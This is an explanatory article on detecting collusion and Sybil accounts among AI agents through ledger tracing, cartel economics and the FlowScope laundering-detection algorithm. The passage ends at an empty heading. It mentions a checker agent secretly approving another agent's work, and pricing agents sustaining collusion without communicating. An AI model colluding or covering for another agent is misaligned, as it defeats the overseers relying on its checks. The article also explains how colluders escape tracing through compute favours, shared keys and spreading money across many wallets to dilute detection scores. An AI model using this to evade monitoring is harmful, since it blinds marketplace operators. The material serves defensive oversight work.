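# Tracing money, compute and credentials to detect hidden coordination among AI agents

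## Accounts, agents and what a balance can show

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions as well as answering questions. It calls software tools, orders goods, rents computing power and pays for what it uses, and all of this leaves entries in somebody's accounts. An investigator can check those accounts for signs that seemingly independent agents are secretly working together or are run by one hidden party. Auditors, bank investigators and nuclear inspectors have long tracked resources for similar purposes, and most knowledge of the method comes from their work. There is little direct evidence on AI agents. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), a long report on the risks of AI systems interacting, cites only four studies of collusion among advanced agents such as those built on large language models, the text-generating systems behind chatbots.

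An online marketplace might have 300 agents, each with a wallet holding a few dollars, a quota of computing power ("compute") and an access key. The key is a secret string of characters that lets anyone who has it use a service. The agents bid for jobs, buy data from one another and rate one another's work. The operator sees 300 accounts and has to work out how many separate parties control them and which agents, if any, are secretly cooperating.

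Much of the infrastructure for such a market exists or is in development. *FinTechs Hand AI Agents the Company Card* (PYMNTS, 2026) reports that financial-technology firms now issue corporate cards to agents, with spending limits and restrictions on merchants. In *Announcing Cloudflare Wallets*, Papper describes the internet infrastructure company's plan to let a human owner fund an Account Wallet and pass limited sums to Virtual Wallets, which agents operate through access keys. An agent might get $10 to try services that cost a few cents per use. Papper also identifies a difficulty for overseers: "one human can spin up dozens of agents under their control". Cloudflare's answer is a readable name tied to the owner's account, but showing it is optional, and Fortune (2026) also reported that users can stay pseudonymous.

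### Who stands behind an account

An overseer has to distinguish between an agent instance, its principal and its account, which the phrase "an agent's account" conflates. An *agent instance* is one running copy of an AI system that can act. Its *principal* is the person or organisation it acts for. The account is an entry in someone's records, with a wallet, a quota or a set of permissions attached.

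According to *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (Gong, 2026), one account may host several agents with different permissions, one agent may act for different principals, and one principal may delegate work to many agents. Ordinary logins do little to tell agents apart. *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) points out that user accounts only separate one user's AI systems from another's, and that the keys programs use to reach a service usually identify a user or a device. An instance can also start other instances, and an investigator may never connect them unless someone links their identifiers to the original's. Anyone who has a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, can run many copies at once, and *AI Identity* (2026) concludes that nobody can ensure an instance is unique without tying it to particular hardware.

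Payment companies have begun to speak of "Know Your Agent" checks, modelled on banks' identity checks on customers. The phrase currently means verifying whose agent is acting and what its principal authorised (Wagman, 2026, *Your AI agent has a wallet. Who answers for its decisions?*). Such checks would help the marketplace operator a good deal, but they would not show whether two properly verified agents, with two real principals, have agreed to coordinate.

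*Collusion* here means hidden cooperation between agents of different principals, or between agents of one operator against that operator's wishes. The second case includes a company that sets one agent to check another's work, where the checker quietly approves everything. *Multi-Agent Risks* starts from the wider definition used in economics and law, secretive cooperation between parties at someone else's expense, and then lists ways in which AI agents make it harder to apply. Economists call collusion explicit when the parties communicate and tacit when they do not. That distinction may be less clear for AI agents, whose decisions can match without communication because of a common cause, such as a shared underlying model. Classic colluders are also rivals who each gain by undercutting the others, so they need a reason to keep cooperating. Agents whose aims already coincide have one, so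 they may never need to pay each other, which would leave no payments to trace.

*Sybil accounts* are accounts that pose as independent although one party controls them all. To an overseer they may look like colluding accounts, but they have a single principal, so there is no agreement to discover. The name comes from Douceur's *The Sybil Attack*, which asks whether a computer network with no central authority to verify identities can keep out false ones by requiring each newcomer to prove it has resources. If the test requires only as much communication capacity, storage or computing power as the weakest honest participant has, a party with ten times that much can present ten identities. If the tests take place one after another, the party can pass with one identity, free the resource and reuse it for the next, without limit.

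The same arithmetic applies to money. If a marketplace requires a $50 deposit from each agent, a party with $500 can open ten accounts. If the operator returns each deposit after a day, the party can open any number of accounts one after another with the same $50. Resource tests make false identities more expensive, but they don't stop a party that can afford them.

### The balance of one account, and of a group

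The basic tool of tracing is an identity that holds for any account over any period:

**opening holdings + inflow − outflow − use = closing holdings**

Inflow is what the account receives from other accounts, outflow is what it sends to them, and use is what its holder consumes. If an agent starts the day with $50, receives $20, sends $30 and consumes nothing, it ends with $40.

Something useful happens when an overseer adds several accounts together. If one agent pays another $40, the same $40 counts as outflow in the payer's line and as inflow in the receiver's, so it drops out of the sum. This is true of every payment inside the group, however many there are. What remains is:

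**group's opening holdings + inflow from outsiders − outflow to outsiders − members' use = group's closing holdings**

An overseer who draws a boundary around a group can check what crossed it without knowing anything about the dealings inside, but this check doesn't reveal those dealings.

Suppose three agents, A, B and C, each start with $50. A pays B $40, B pays C $38, and C pays A $35. No money enters or leaves the group.

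| Agent | Opening | Received | Paid | Closing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $50 | $35 | $40 | $45 |
| B | $50 | $40 | $38 | $52 |
| C | $50 | $38 | $35 | $53 |
| Total | $150 | $113 | $113 | $150 |

The total is still $150 and every line adds up. The agents paid one another $113, but no agent's balance changed by more than $5. Reducing each of the three payments by $35 would leave every closing balance unchanged, so $105 of the $113 was circular. An auditor who checks only totals will approve these accounts, but one who checks who paid whom will want to know why three agents sent nearly the same sum in a circle.

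Suppose the records are as above, but the overseer finds $43 in C's wallet instead of $53. This is a *balance gap*, a difference between the balance the records imply and the one someone measures. Either C made a $10 payment that nobody recorded, or there is an error in the records or the count. The gap alone does not show which. If C secretly passed the $10 to B, then B holds $62 instead of the expected $52, the two gaps cancel, and the group's total is still $150. Checking that total detects unrecorded transfers into or out of the group, but to detect a hidden transfer between members, the overseer has to count each wallet separately.

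The ring of payments is a different kind of finding, a *flow pattern*, which is a suspicious structure in transfers that are fully recorded and balance correctly. Money launderers create such patterns on purpose. *Graph Computing for Financial Crime and Fraud Detection* (Kurshan and Shen, 2021) describes a stage called layering, in which they move funds through repeated transfers between shell companies and individuals to conceal where the money came from. A bank can record each of these transfers correctly. Spending caps also give little protection, because each payment in the ring would fall within a $50 limit. InfoQ's *Cloudflare Wallets Arrives Late to x402* (2026) makes this criticism of Cloudflare's design, which limits single payments but leaves control over sequences of payments to the software built on top of it.

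A flow pattern alone can't distinguish honest trade from a sham. Perhaps A bought data from B, B rented computing power from C, and C paid A for a translation, but the money ledger would look the same if nothing had been delivered. The overseer also needs to know what each payment bought. Gong proposes that every payment by an institution's agent carry evidence linking it to the agent's instructions, its budget, the quoted price and a receipt for delivery, and adds that no common standard for such evidence has emerged. Even a real anomaly need not involve a plan. *Agent Contracts* (Ye and Tan, 2026) recounts a case from late 2025 in which two agents in a four-agent research system kept asking each other for clarification for eleven days. The team noticed when a bill for $47,000 arrived. An outside observer would again have seen intense activity between two agents that produced nothing.

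### Money, compute and credentials

The balance identity works best for money, because money on a ledger is a *conserved resource*: one holder loses what another gains. Even a transaction fee goes to somebody, so the "use" term is close to zero and even a small unexplained gap should be investigated. An overseer can also count every wallet at the same moment. This prevents a recycled deposit from being counted twice, since the same $50 cannot be in two wallets at once.

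Unlike money, processor time can't be saved. An hour of it is gone whether or not anyone used it, so an overseer has only a meter reading, with no stock to count. *Rate limits*, from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, lists limits on customers' requests per minute and input and output tokens per minute (a token is a short piece of text), plus a spending limit beyond which requests fail. If an agent has a quota of 100,000 tokens and the meter reads 60,000, the remaining 40,000 is calculated from that reading, so it will agree with the meter even if the meter is wrong. An overseer can check payment records independently by counting what is in a wallet, but checking compute records requires a second measurement from another source, which has its own errors.

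A rule can impose a kind of conservation on compute. In Ye and Tan's scheme, an agent that hands out work also hands out parts of its budget, and those parts may never add up to more than its own budget. This limits what agents are allowed to use, but their actual use is harder to control because the number of tokens a model consumes varies from run to run and, as Ye and Tan note, is known only afterwards.

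Compute use can also be hard to trace to individual agents because it is often metered by account. On the French developer Mistral's platform, for example, all the keys in one workspace draw on the same limits (*Manage Workspace usage and limits*). An overseer who sees only the workspace's total cannot tell which agent ran what. Favours in compute also leave no record of a transfer. If agent A runs a long calculation for agent B's benefit, only A's metered usage rises, and nothing in either agent's record connects them. If A had given B money instead, there would be a record of the payment.

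Credentials, meaning keys, passwords and other proofs of permission, are the most awkward of the three to trace. If A gives B a copy of its key, the balance identity fails, because A opened with one key, sent one out and still closed with one. The same happens if the key is stolen, and *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) lists theft among the weaknesses of giving agents identifiers. The service that accepts the key receives the same valid key whoever sends it. It can shut the key off, and it may have a full list of the keys it created. When a customer closes a workspace at Anthropic, for instance, every key created for that workspace is shut off too. But such a list doesn't show which agents hold copies of the keys.

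How much an agent can do with a copied credential depends on the kind of credential. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), most organisations treat their automated systems' identities as service accounts, whose long-lived keys carry standing permissions that nobody reviews. The book recommends giving an agent a short-lived token that names the human principal, the task, the permitted tools, the budget and an expiry time. A copy of such a token permits less and stops working sooner, but two agents can still use it until it expires. *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) describes the remaining problem, which is that two workers can hold the same narrow permission while only one of them may consume the last unit of budget.

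Single-use credentials deal with that. In the protocol of *Provable Authority* (2026), the system first reserves the necessary capacity against the agent's limits and only then issues a credential good for one action. Whoever presents it first uses it up, and any copies become worthless. Credentials of this sort can go into a book much as coins can:

**credentials issued = used + expired or cancelled + still outstanding**

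With ordinary, reusable keys, the nearest substitute is a log of each time a key is issued or used. The overseer can compare the service's record of uses with the rightful holder's and ask about any that appear in only one of them. But a holder who lent the key out on purpose can claim the extra uses as its own.

### Double-entry bookkeeping and reconciliation

Double-entry bookkeeping, which businesses have used for more than five centuries, makes internal transfers cancel in the records themselves. The bookkeeper enters each transaction twice, as a debit in one account and an equal credit in another, so total debits always equal total credits and a one-sided entry puts the books out of balance. In *On Double-Entry Bookkeeping*, Ellerman (2014) showed that the method has a precise mathematical basis. An account is a pair of unsigned numbers, one for each side, and its value is the difference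 between them. The pair contains information that the difference does not. In the ring, B received $40 and paid $38, a difference of $2. An agent that received $2 and did nothing else has the same difference, but their pairs differ. Ellerman's treatment extends to accounts that hold several types of property side by side, so in principle one set of books could record both an agent's dollars and its single-use credentials. Double entry cannot expose an invented transaction, because the books still balance when a bookkeeper enters a fictitious sale correctly on both sides.

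For that, auditors rely on *reconciliation*, which means comparing two independently kept records of the same activity and explaining every difference. A company reconciles its bank account by comparing its own cash book with the bank's statement line by line. Some differences are harmless, such as a cheque that has not cleared or a fee that the company forgot to enter, but others are payments that nobody authorised. The method works only if the records are independent. If A and B are Sybil accounts, A's record of the $40 payment will agree with B's because the same party wrote both. Auditors therefore need a record that the suspects do not control, such as the wallet provider's. For compute, an overseer can compare the provider's invoice with the work that the agents report having done.

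Zhu and Wang give an example of such a difference. A coordinating agent has permission for two payments and passes one to each of two workers. The first worker makes its payment. The second sends its payment request, but the reply gets lost, so the controlling software treats that worker as failed and returns its permission to the pool. The first worker receives this permission and pays again. Then the second worker's delayed payment goes through. The payment provider now has a record of three payments against an authorisation for two, although each step was reasonable given the information the software had. The extra payment resulted from a lost reply, not collusion. Zhu and Wang's remedy is to add a column to the ledger for quarantined permissions, whose outcome is uncertain. These still count towards the total issued, but no other worker can spend them until the provider confirms what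 happened.

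## Price-fixing cartels and when colluders must pay one another

When one colluder gives up a sale it could have won, or sells more than its share, somebody may expect compensation. A payment that provides it is called a *side payment*. Under the International Steel Agreement of 1926, a country that exceeded its quota paid $4 a ton into a common fund, and a country that fell short drew out $2 a ton (Harrington and Skrzypacz, 2011, *Private Monitoring and Communication in Cartels*). Other groups collude without paying anyone, so an overseer who searches the ledger for transfers between them will find none.

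### Bidding rings

A bidding ring is a group of bidders who agree not to compete in an auction. In *Bidding Rings*, McAfee and McMillan (1992) compared a "strong" cartel, which can make side payments and keep newcomers out, with a "weak" one, which cannot make side payments. They found that a strong cartel in effect auctions the good again among its members, while a weak cartel can do no better than submit identical bids.

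Suppose a seller will accept any bid of $100 or more, and three ring members value the item at $200, $160 and $130. Each knows only its own valuation. If they can pay one another, they hold a private auction beforehand, and the member with the $200 valuation wins it with a bid of, say, $150. The winner then buys the item from the seller for $100 and splits the other $50 between the two losers. The member with the $160 valuation has no reason to bid more than $150, because it would gain less than $10 by winning and it gets $25 for losing. The item goes to the member who values it most, and the ring gains $100 in total.

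Without payments, the members can't find out which of them values the item most, because they would all claim a high valuation if they didn't have to pay the others for winning. Instead, they all bid $100 and leave the seller to pick one, perhaps by lot. Their average gain is then about $63, the mean of $100, $60 and $30. The seller does equally badly either way. A ring that pays leaves a record of two transfers from the winner to firms that sold it nothing, while the only evidence from a ring that doesn't is three identical bids, which the auctioneer can see but an auditor of the members' accounts can't.

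### Lysine and citric acid

In the early 1990s the five main producers of lysine, an amino acid that farmers add to pig and poultry feed, formed a cartel. At first they agreed only on prices. According to Harrington's *How Do Cartels Operate?* (2006), the price rose to $0.98 a pound after November 1992 but was back at $0.68 by March 1993. The firms then turned to sales quotas. The European Commission's *Commission Decision of 7 June 2000* (2001) describes a December 1993 meeting in Tokyo that set quotas for the following year: 84,000 tonnes for Ajinomoto of Japan, 67,000 tonnes plus part of any growth for the American company Archer Daniels Midland (ADM), and 46,000 tonnes for Kyowa, also of Japan. Each firm reported its monthly sales to Ajinomoto.

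A firm that finished the year over its quota had to buy lysine from one that finished under, as Kanji Mimoto, the Ajinomoto manager who kept the figures, explained in court. It is less clear how much lysine changed hands this way. In May 1994 Ajinomoto told Sewon, a Korean producer, that it was over its share and would have to buy the excess at the end of the year. Sewon replied that its quota was higher than Ajinomoto claimed. That December Ajinomoto offered to buy 6,000 tonnes from Sewon and sell them under its own brand if Sewon limited its own sales to 40,000 tonnes. Sewon refused. A month later the members compared the 1994 sales with the quotas and decided that the differences were "not excessive". The European Commission describes no completed purchase in its account of the meetings up to that point.

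The citric acid cartel left records of actual volumes. Citric acid goes into soft drinks, jam and detergents, and four producers met at a hotel in Basel in March 1991 to divide the market. The European Commission's *Commission Decision of 5 December 2001* (2002) gives their final quotas as 32% for Haarmann & Reimer, 26.3% for ADM, 23% for Jungbunzlauer, 13.7% for Hoffmann-La Roche and 5% for Cerestar, which joined later. The price in Europe rose by 40% in 14 months. Here too, a firm that exceeded its quota one year had to buy citric acid the next year from the firms that had fallen short of theirs.

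By November 1991 Haarmann & Reimer was so far over its quota, and ADM so far under, that Haarmann & Reimer was supposed to buy 7,000 tonnes from ADM, which it was reluctant to do. At a meeting in Jerusalem in May 1992, the Hoffmann-La Roche executive who chaired the cartel warned that refusing would destroy the trust that held the group together. Haarmann & Reimer gave in, and by ADM's calculation bought almost 7,200 tonnes from it between 1992 and 1995. Cerestar sold Haarmann & Reimer another 828 tonnes of citric acid and a related salt. The members waived compensation for 1992 sales because everyone was close enough to quota.

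### Why the purchases held the agreement together

A purchase from a competitor works as a side payment as long as the price is above the cost of production. The cartel's list price in Europe was 2,800 German marks a tonne from mid-1992. If a tonne cost 2,000 marks to make and Haarmann & Reimer paid the list price, ADM would have made a profit of 5.6 million marks on 7,000 tonnes. Both assumptions are illustrative, since Harrington and Skrzypacz could find no record of what cartel members charged one another.

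Their paper shows why such transfers stop members from undercutting the agreed price. In their model each of n firms pays an amount z for every unit it reports selling, and the other firms share the payment equally. A firm that takes a sale from a rival pays z and also loses its share of what the rival would have paid, so the sale costs it an extra

**z + z/(n − 1) = nz/(n − 1)**

With five firms and a z of 8 cents a pound, that is 10 cents a pound on top of the cost of production. Each firm, considering only its own profit, then sets a higher price than it otherwise would.

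The obvious way to cheat is to underreport sales. Hiding a unit saves z, and nobody can prove that a sale did not take place. In the model, members deter underreporting by making a price war more likely when total reported sales are low. A member gains nothing by hiding a unit if the added risk of a price war, multiplied by the future profit it would destroy, is at least z. This works only if demand is fairly steady. In the simplest version, average demand must exceed 1 − 1/n of its maximum with n firms, or 80% with five. Otherwise, even honest reports are low too often, and the price wars cancel the gains from collusion.

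Besides using incentives, the real cartels ran their own version of reconciliation. The citric acid firms compared members' reports with the total sales published by their trade association. Harrington and Skrzypacz write that independent Swiss auditors checked the reports, but the European Commission found that nobody had audited them independently. The likely explanation is that a Swiss firm audited the association's anonymous totals. In the cartel for sorbates, which are food preservatives, members noticed that Japan's official export figures exceeded what the Japanese producers had reported to the group. The difference, which they called "grey material", was a balance gap in the strict sense. Lysine producers cheated as well. Harrington cites a memo about 3,500 tonnes that Ajinomoto had concealed from the cartel's auditors.

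### What the purchases revealed

Harrington turned the practice into a warning sign for investigators. The sign is that one firm sells more than its historical share while another sells less, and in the next period the first buys a large amount from the second. He based it on about 20 prosecuted cartels, with no comparison group of innocent firms, so we can't tell how many innocent firms it would flag.

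Tracing payments would probably miss quite a few cartels. Citric acid producers regularly bought from one another for ordinary commercial reasons, so the cartel's purchases aroused no suspicion, according to Harrington and Skrzypacz. The purchases were also small, which Haarmann & Reimer put at under 2% of its average annual sales worldwide. Settling once a year probably reduced the payments too, since a firm that is over quota in March and under it in September may owe nothing by December. Members also tried to avoid owing anything. In the lysine cartel, when ADM's sales fell behind, the others slowed their own until it caught up.

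Investigators discovered neither cartel through its purchases. The FBI searched ADM in 1992, and the head of its lysine division began to cooperate with investigators. The European Commission learned of the American investigation into citric acid in 1995, and the companies later confessed. According to the survey *Detecting Cartels*, economic analysis had played little part in discovering cartels. The purchases became useful evidence once the authorities knew what to look for. When Haarmann & Reimer argued that the tonnage was insignificant, the Commission answered that even small purchases "shed a great deal of light" on how hard the members had worked to keep to their quotas.

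### Repetition instead of payment

Some cartels settled debts without any transfer between members. In the market for sodium gluconate, an industrial chemical, a firm that oversold got a smaller quota the next year. This is possible because the same firms expect to keep dealing with one another, and a standard calculation shows when that expectation is enough.

Take n firms with identical products and identical costs. Customers buy from the cheapest, and firms that charge the same price share the market equally. Let π be the total profit per period at the agreed price. Let δ be the discount factor, meaning the value today of a dollar due next period. A firm that keeps to the agreement earns π/n in every period, which is worth

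**π/n × (1 + δ + δ² + …) = π / [n(1 − δ)]**

A firm that cheats trims its price slightly, takes the whole market and earns almost π, but only once. The others respond by selling at cost from then on, which leaves no profit for anyone. Keeping to the agreement is therefore worthwhile if π / [n(1 − δ)] ≥ π, or

**δ ≥ 1 − 1/n**

Two firms can collude if they value next period's dollar at 50 cents or more, while five firms must value it at 80 cents or more and ten at 90. No money moves between them, so their accounts look the same as those of competitors who happen to charge high prices. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid, 2026) describes simulated pricing programs that learned to keep prices above the competitive level without communicating. Researchers have since looked for the same behaviour in language-model agents.

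The calculation assumes that everyone notices a price cut at once. But buyers of lysine and citric acid negotiated privately, so producers could not see what their rivals charged. Harrington cites a theoretical result that when firms can observe one another's sales but not their prices, the threat of a price war can't sustain collusion by itself, but can when combined with compensating purchases. Hidden prices are therefore one reason for colluders to pay one another. Another reason, seen in bidding rings, is that members may value the prize differently and can't otherwise find out who should get it.

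### Taking turns

In *bid rotation*, ring members take turns winning. The others deliberately bid high or stay out, and they get the same help when their own turns come. The zinc phosphate cartel similarly passed a large customer, Teknos, from member to member. When one firm had sold less than its quota, the others let it supply Teknos for six months.

Rotation takes more patience than sharing every sale. The member most tempted to cheat is the one that has just won, because its next turn is n − 1 periods away. Waiting earns it π at that turn and every n periods afterwards, while taking the current contract earns it π now and nothing later. By the same reasoning as before, it will wait only if δⁿ⁻¹ + δⁿ ≥ 1.

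| Number of firms | Lowest δ, sharing every sale | Lowest δ, taking turns |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.62 |
| 3 | 0.67 | 0.75 |
| 5 | 0.80 | 0.86 |
| 10 | 0.90 | 0.93 |

The only payments in a bid rotation go from customers to winners, so an investigator has to look at who wins. If three equally strong bidders competed honestly for twelve contracts, the chance that they would win in a perfectly repeating order is about 1 in 89,000. But a ring can shuffle the order and still even out the wins over time, and honest firms sometimes alternate because a builder who is busy with one contract bids high on the next. Even so, Idowu and colleagues cite work in which machine-learning classifiers used rotation and the spread of bids to reliably separate collusive tenders from competitive ones. Those classifiers learned from known cartel cases, and there is no comparable collection of cases for AI agents.

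### One purse or several

A party that runs several Sybil accounts has none of these problems. It keeps the profit whichever account wins, so it gains nothing by having one account cheat another. Putting n = 1 into the repeated-game condition gives δ ≥ 0, which always holds. Sybil accounts can therefore coordinate perfectly in a single auction, without payments among themselves or the prospect of future auctions.

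The owner of a group of Sybil accounts still has to fund them, and eventually has to withdraw the earnings unless he or she spends them directly from the accounts. An investigator looking for Sybil accounts should therefore look first at who funded them and where the withdrawals went. A shared source isn't proof of common ownership, since a payment company may fund thousands of unrelated customers.

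Agents with separate principals will usually have separate funding and withdrawals, so those records may look innocent. If the agents collude, any trace lies between them, in a payment, a purchase at an odd price, or the pattern of who wins. They may also leave no trace in the accounts, most likely where prices are public and the agents meet often. Agents that trade every hour and discount the future at 10% a year have a δ of about 0.99999 per round, while 300 identical sellers need only 0.9967 to sustain collusion, so too little patience would hardly be an obstacle. New entrants might be, because Idowu and colleagues list high barriers to entry among the conditions for collusion, and on an open marketplace anyone can launch another agent and undercut the group.

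These inferences come from studying profit-seeking firms, and they apply reasonably well to agents that trade for different owners. They apply less well when the colluding agents work for the same operator, as with the checker that approves everything. Neither the checker nor the agent it checks has money of its own, and the checker may want nothing in return.

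## FlowScope and the tracing of money through bank accounts

Colluders can pay each other through intermediate accounts, and the owner of many Sybil accounts can collect their earnings the same way, so that no single transfer connects the sender to the final recipient. Money launderers have long moved funds like this, and much of what investigators know about following such chains comes from banks. In *FlowScope*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2020) presented an algorithm that searches a bank's records for groups of accounts that receive large sums and pass nearly all of the money on. Later researchers have often compared their own methods with it.

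### Why launderers use chains

Many banks screen transfers with fixed rules, such as raising an alert when a transfer exceeds a certain amount. American law has long required banks to report transactions above $10,000. Criminals respond by smurfing, which means splitting large sums and sending the parts through other people's accounts. *GARG-AML against Smurfing* (Deprez, Baesens and colleagues, 2025) describes the practice in detail.

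Suppose a criminal wants to move $90,000 from account A to account E. A single transfer would raise an alert, so A sends $9,000 to each of ten people, who each send it on to E. The bank records twenty transfers of $9,000, each too small to raise an alert. Adding up the transfers between each pair of accounts doesn't help, because no pair exchanges more than $9,000. A rule on A's total payments would flag A, but it would also flag any small firm on payday.

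The ten people in between are money mules. Some are young or short of money and opened an account in return for quick cash. Others have had their accounts hacked without knowing it. Each of their accounts is a *middle account*, which receives money and passes nearly all of it on.

Fixed rules also raise too many alerts. Tariq and Hassani (2026), in *Extracting Money Laundering Transactions from Quasi-Temporal Graph Representation*, cite an estimate that 95% of automatic alerts are false, while most suspicious activity goes unnoticed. They propose a detector trained on labelled cases, which a bank can build only if it has enough labelled cases.

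An investigator without labels can start by testing accounts one at a time. Climaco (2026), in *An Interpretable Approach to Money Laundering Detection in Transaction Graphs*, did this on Ethereum, a blockchain where anyone can read every transfer. He started from an address under US sanctions and collected eight months of transfers among 11,978 addresses connected to it. His program flagged an address if, at least three times, it received $5,000 or more and sent on the same amount, give or take 1%, within about three and a half hours. It flagged 283 addresses. Together with the addresses that paid them or received money from them, they formed a network of 1,690 addresses, six of them under sanctions.

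Climaco found that 98.3% of these addresses were connected to one another, which he takes as a sign of organisation. But he had built his data by working outwards from a single address, so we would expect most of what he found to be connected. We also can't tell from six sanctioned addresses how many of the 283 belonged to launderers. The test pairs individual transfers, so it misses an account that receives one large sum and sends it on in several smaller ones. FlowScope avoids this problem by working with totals, and it judges whole groups of accounts together.

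### How FlowScope scores a flow

FlowScope sorts accounts into sources, middle accounts and destinations. Sources and destinations are accounts at other banks, where sources mainly send money in and destinations mainly receive it. The candidates for middle accounts are those held by the bank's own customers.

Li and colleagues assume that launderers move a lot of money among few accounts, because they control a limited number of accounts and have to move large sums quickly. They also assume that launderers empty their middle accounts, because a bank may freeze whatever is left there.

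Both traits enter the score. For each middle account in a group, FlowScope adds up what the account received from the group's sources and what it sent to the group's destinations. Call the smaller total f and the larger one q. Then f is the most that can have travelled through the account from one end of the group to the other. The difference, q − f, is money that stayed behind, went to outsiders or, if the account sent more than it received, came from somewhere else. The score of the group is

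**g = Σ [f − λ(q − f)] / n**

where the sum runs over the middle accounts, n is the number of accounts of all kinds in the group, and λ is the penalty for each unit of imbalance.

If λ = 1 and a group has one account of each kind, a middle account that receives 100 and sends 98 has f = 98 and q = 100, so it contributes 98 − 2 = 96. Dividing by the three accounts gives a score of 32. If the middle account sends only 40, it contributes 40 − 60 = −20, and the score is −6.7. An ordinary customer who receives a salary and saves some of it, or spends it in many shops, will usually lower a group's score.

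In their experiments, Li and colleagues set λ to 4, assuming that launderers can afford an imbalance of at most a quarter of the money they launder. An account must then forward more than 80% of what it receives to raise the score. An account that receives 100 and forwards 98 adds 90 to the score, while one that forwards 40 subtracts 200. Accuracy changed little when they tried other values of λ.

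### Searching for the best group

A bank can't score every possible group. Even 40 accounts can form more than a trillion groups, and the bank in Li and colleagues' tests had records on 6.13 million. FlowScope therefore starts with all the accounts and removes them one by one. It gives each account a weight. For a source or a destination, the weight is the total amount it exchanges with the rest of the group. For a middle account, it is

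**f − [λ/(1 + λ)] × q**

which is the account's contribution to the score divided by 1 + λ. At every step FlowScope removes the account with the lowest weight, recalculates the weights of the accounts that dealt with it, and records the new score. It stops when no sources, no middle accounts or no destinations are left, and returns the group that had the highest score along the way.

Suppose λ is again 1 and a source sends 100 to each of two middle accounts. The first forwards 98 to the destination, and the second forwards 40. The source has a weight of 200 and the destination 138. The first middle account has a weight of 98 − 50 = 48, and the second has 40 − 50 = −10. The four accounts score (96 − 20)/4 = 19. FlowScope removes the second middle account, which has the lowest weight, and the score rises to 96/3 = 32. The first middle account now has the lowest weight, and removing it ends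 the search, so FlowScope returns the highest-scoring group, the remaining three accounts before that last removal.

Launderers may pass money through more than one layer of middle accounts. To find longer chains, FlowScope places several copies of the bank's own accounts one after another between the sources and the destinations. It runs the search for each chain length up to a chosen maximum and keeps the best result. The running time grows almost in proportion to the number of transfers, so it is practical for a large bank.

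### Tests on bank data

Li and colleagues used a week of transfers from August 2017 at an unnamed bank and six years of records from a Czech bank in the 1990s. They formed laundering groups from randomly chosen accounts and added invented transfers from sources through middle accounts to destinations. They also added small payments to legitimate accounts as camouflage. In some tests they varied the sum laundered, and in others they spread a fixed sum over more and more accounts.

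The FlowScope paper measures accuracy by recall, the share of guilty accounts that a method flags, and precision, the share of flagged accounts that are guilty. The F-measure combines the two as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). If 15 accounts are guilty and a method flags 20 accounts, 12 of them guilty, its recall is 0.8, its precision is 0.6 and its F-measure is 0.69. The table gives the average F-measure over each range of tests, for groups with sources, middle accounts and destinations in the ratio 7:5:3. The rival methods search for unusually dense groups of transfers, but they examine only one step of transfers at a time.

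| Method | Unnamed bank, varying sum | Unnamed bank, varying accounts | Czech bank, varying sum | Czech bank, varying accounts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FlowScope | 0.76 | 0.84 | 0.97 | 0.90 |
| SpokEn | 0.63 | 0.71 | 0.73 | 0.90 |
| D-Cube (better of two versions) | 0.53 | 0.78 | 0.58 | 0.73 |
| Fraudar | 0.53 | 0.70 | 0.59 | 0.83 |
| HoloScope | 0.38 | 0.55 | 0.04 | 0.82 |

With two other ratios included, FlowScope came first in ten of twelve such comparisons. Its advantage was largest when the sums were small. At the unnamed bank, it kept an F-measure of at least 0.9 for sums as low as $76 million, while the lowest sum for SpokEn, the next best, was $122 million.

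The unnamed bank's records also contained one real laundering case, in which investigators had labelled 4 sources, 12 middle accounts and 2 destinations. One middle account had received about 452 million yuan and sent on almost all of it. Li and colleagues scaled the laundered sums down and then gradually back up to their true size. FlowScope reached a given accuracy at sums about 10% lower than the other methods did, and it was the only method to flag all 18 labelled accounts and no others.

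This is encouraging, but it is a single case. The invented schemes are weaker evidence because their middle accounts forwarded all the laundered money they received, which is exactly what raises the score. FlowScope did much worse in an independent test by Deprez and colleagues, who hid smurfing schemes in 66 artificial networks. Its precision averaged 0.42 and its F-measure 0.19. But the test put FlowScope at a disadvantage by counting every transfer as 1, regardless of size. The algorithm had data on who paid whom but not on the amounts, which it mostly relies on.

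### How much money can pass unnoticed

Removing accounts one at a time doesn't always lead to the best group. Li and colleagues proved a limit on how far FlowScope can fall short, and from it they derived a limit on the money that launderers can move without detection. For chains with one layer of middle accounts, it is

**laundered money per account ≤ (r × g + λε) / (1 − λη)**

Here g is the score of the group that FlowScope returns, and ε is the largest sum that any laundering account exchanged with honest accounts as camouflage. The term η is the total imbalance in the middle accounts as a fraction of the money laundered. Finally, r is the total number of remaining accounts divided by the number of remaining middle accounts, both counted just before FlowScope removes the first member of the best group.

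By definition, the best group's score is its laundered money per account multiplied by 1 − λη. Li and colleagues show that this score can't exceed r × g + λε. Dividing that limit by 1 − λη gives the formula.

If FlowScope returns a group that scores 50, r is 1.2 and the launderers use no camouflage, they can have moved at most 60 units per account. With λ = 4, leaving an eighth of the money behind doubles the limit to 120, and leaving a quarter removes it. A bank can't calculate the limit exactly because r, ε and η all depend on the group it hasn't found, so it has to assume values for them.

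The bigger weakness is that the limit applies per account, so a group can move more money by adding accounts. At 60 units each, 12 accounts can move 720 units and 1,200 can move 72,000. Adding middle accounts also lowers the score. If one source sends 1,000 units through 10 middle accounts to one destination, and nothing stays behind, the score is 1,000/12, or about 83. If the same sum goes through 100 middle accounts, the score is 1,000/102, or about 10. Making the chain longer doesn't lower the score in this way, because the money counts again in every layer. Two layers of 10 middle accounts give 2,000/22, or about 91.

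This weakness is tolerable at a bank, because each new account requires an identity check and usually a mule, who wants payment and may talk to the police. FlowScope was tested only on bank accounts, so what follows about AI agents is an inference from its formula. If one person can open dozens of agent wallets in an afternoon, the assumption that launderers have few accounts fails, and so does the score. A marketplace could partly restore that assumption by charging a nonrefundable fee for each account. At $5 per account, sending $1,000 through 100 wallets would cost half the money. The assumption that launderers empty their middle accounts should hold up better, because a marketplace can freeze a wallet just as a bank can freeze an account.

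FlowScope ranks groups by the money they move, so a $100 side payment between two agents, sent through one middle account, would score at most 33. Any business in the same records that moves thousands of dollars through a few accounts would rank far above it. The method is better suited to finding a Sybil owner, because the earnings of many accounts have to come together somewhere, and the total may be large.

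### Time, chain length and extra accounts

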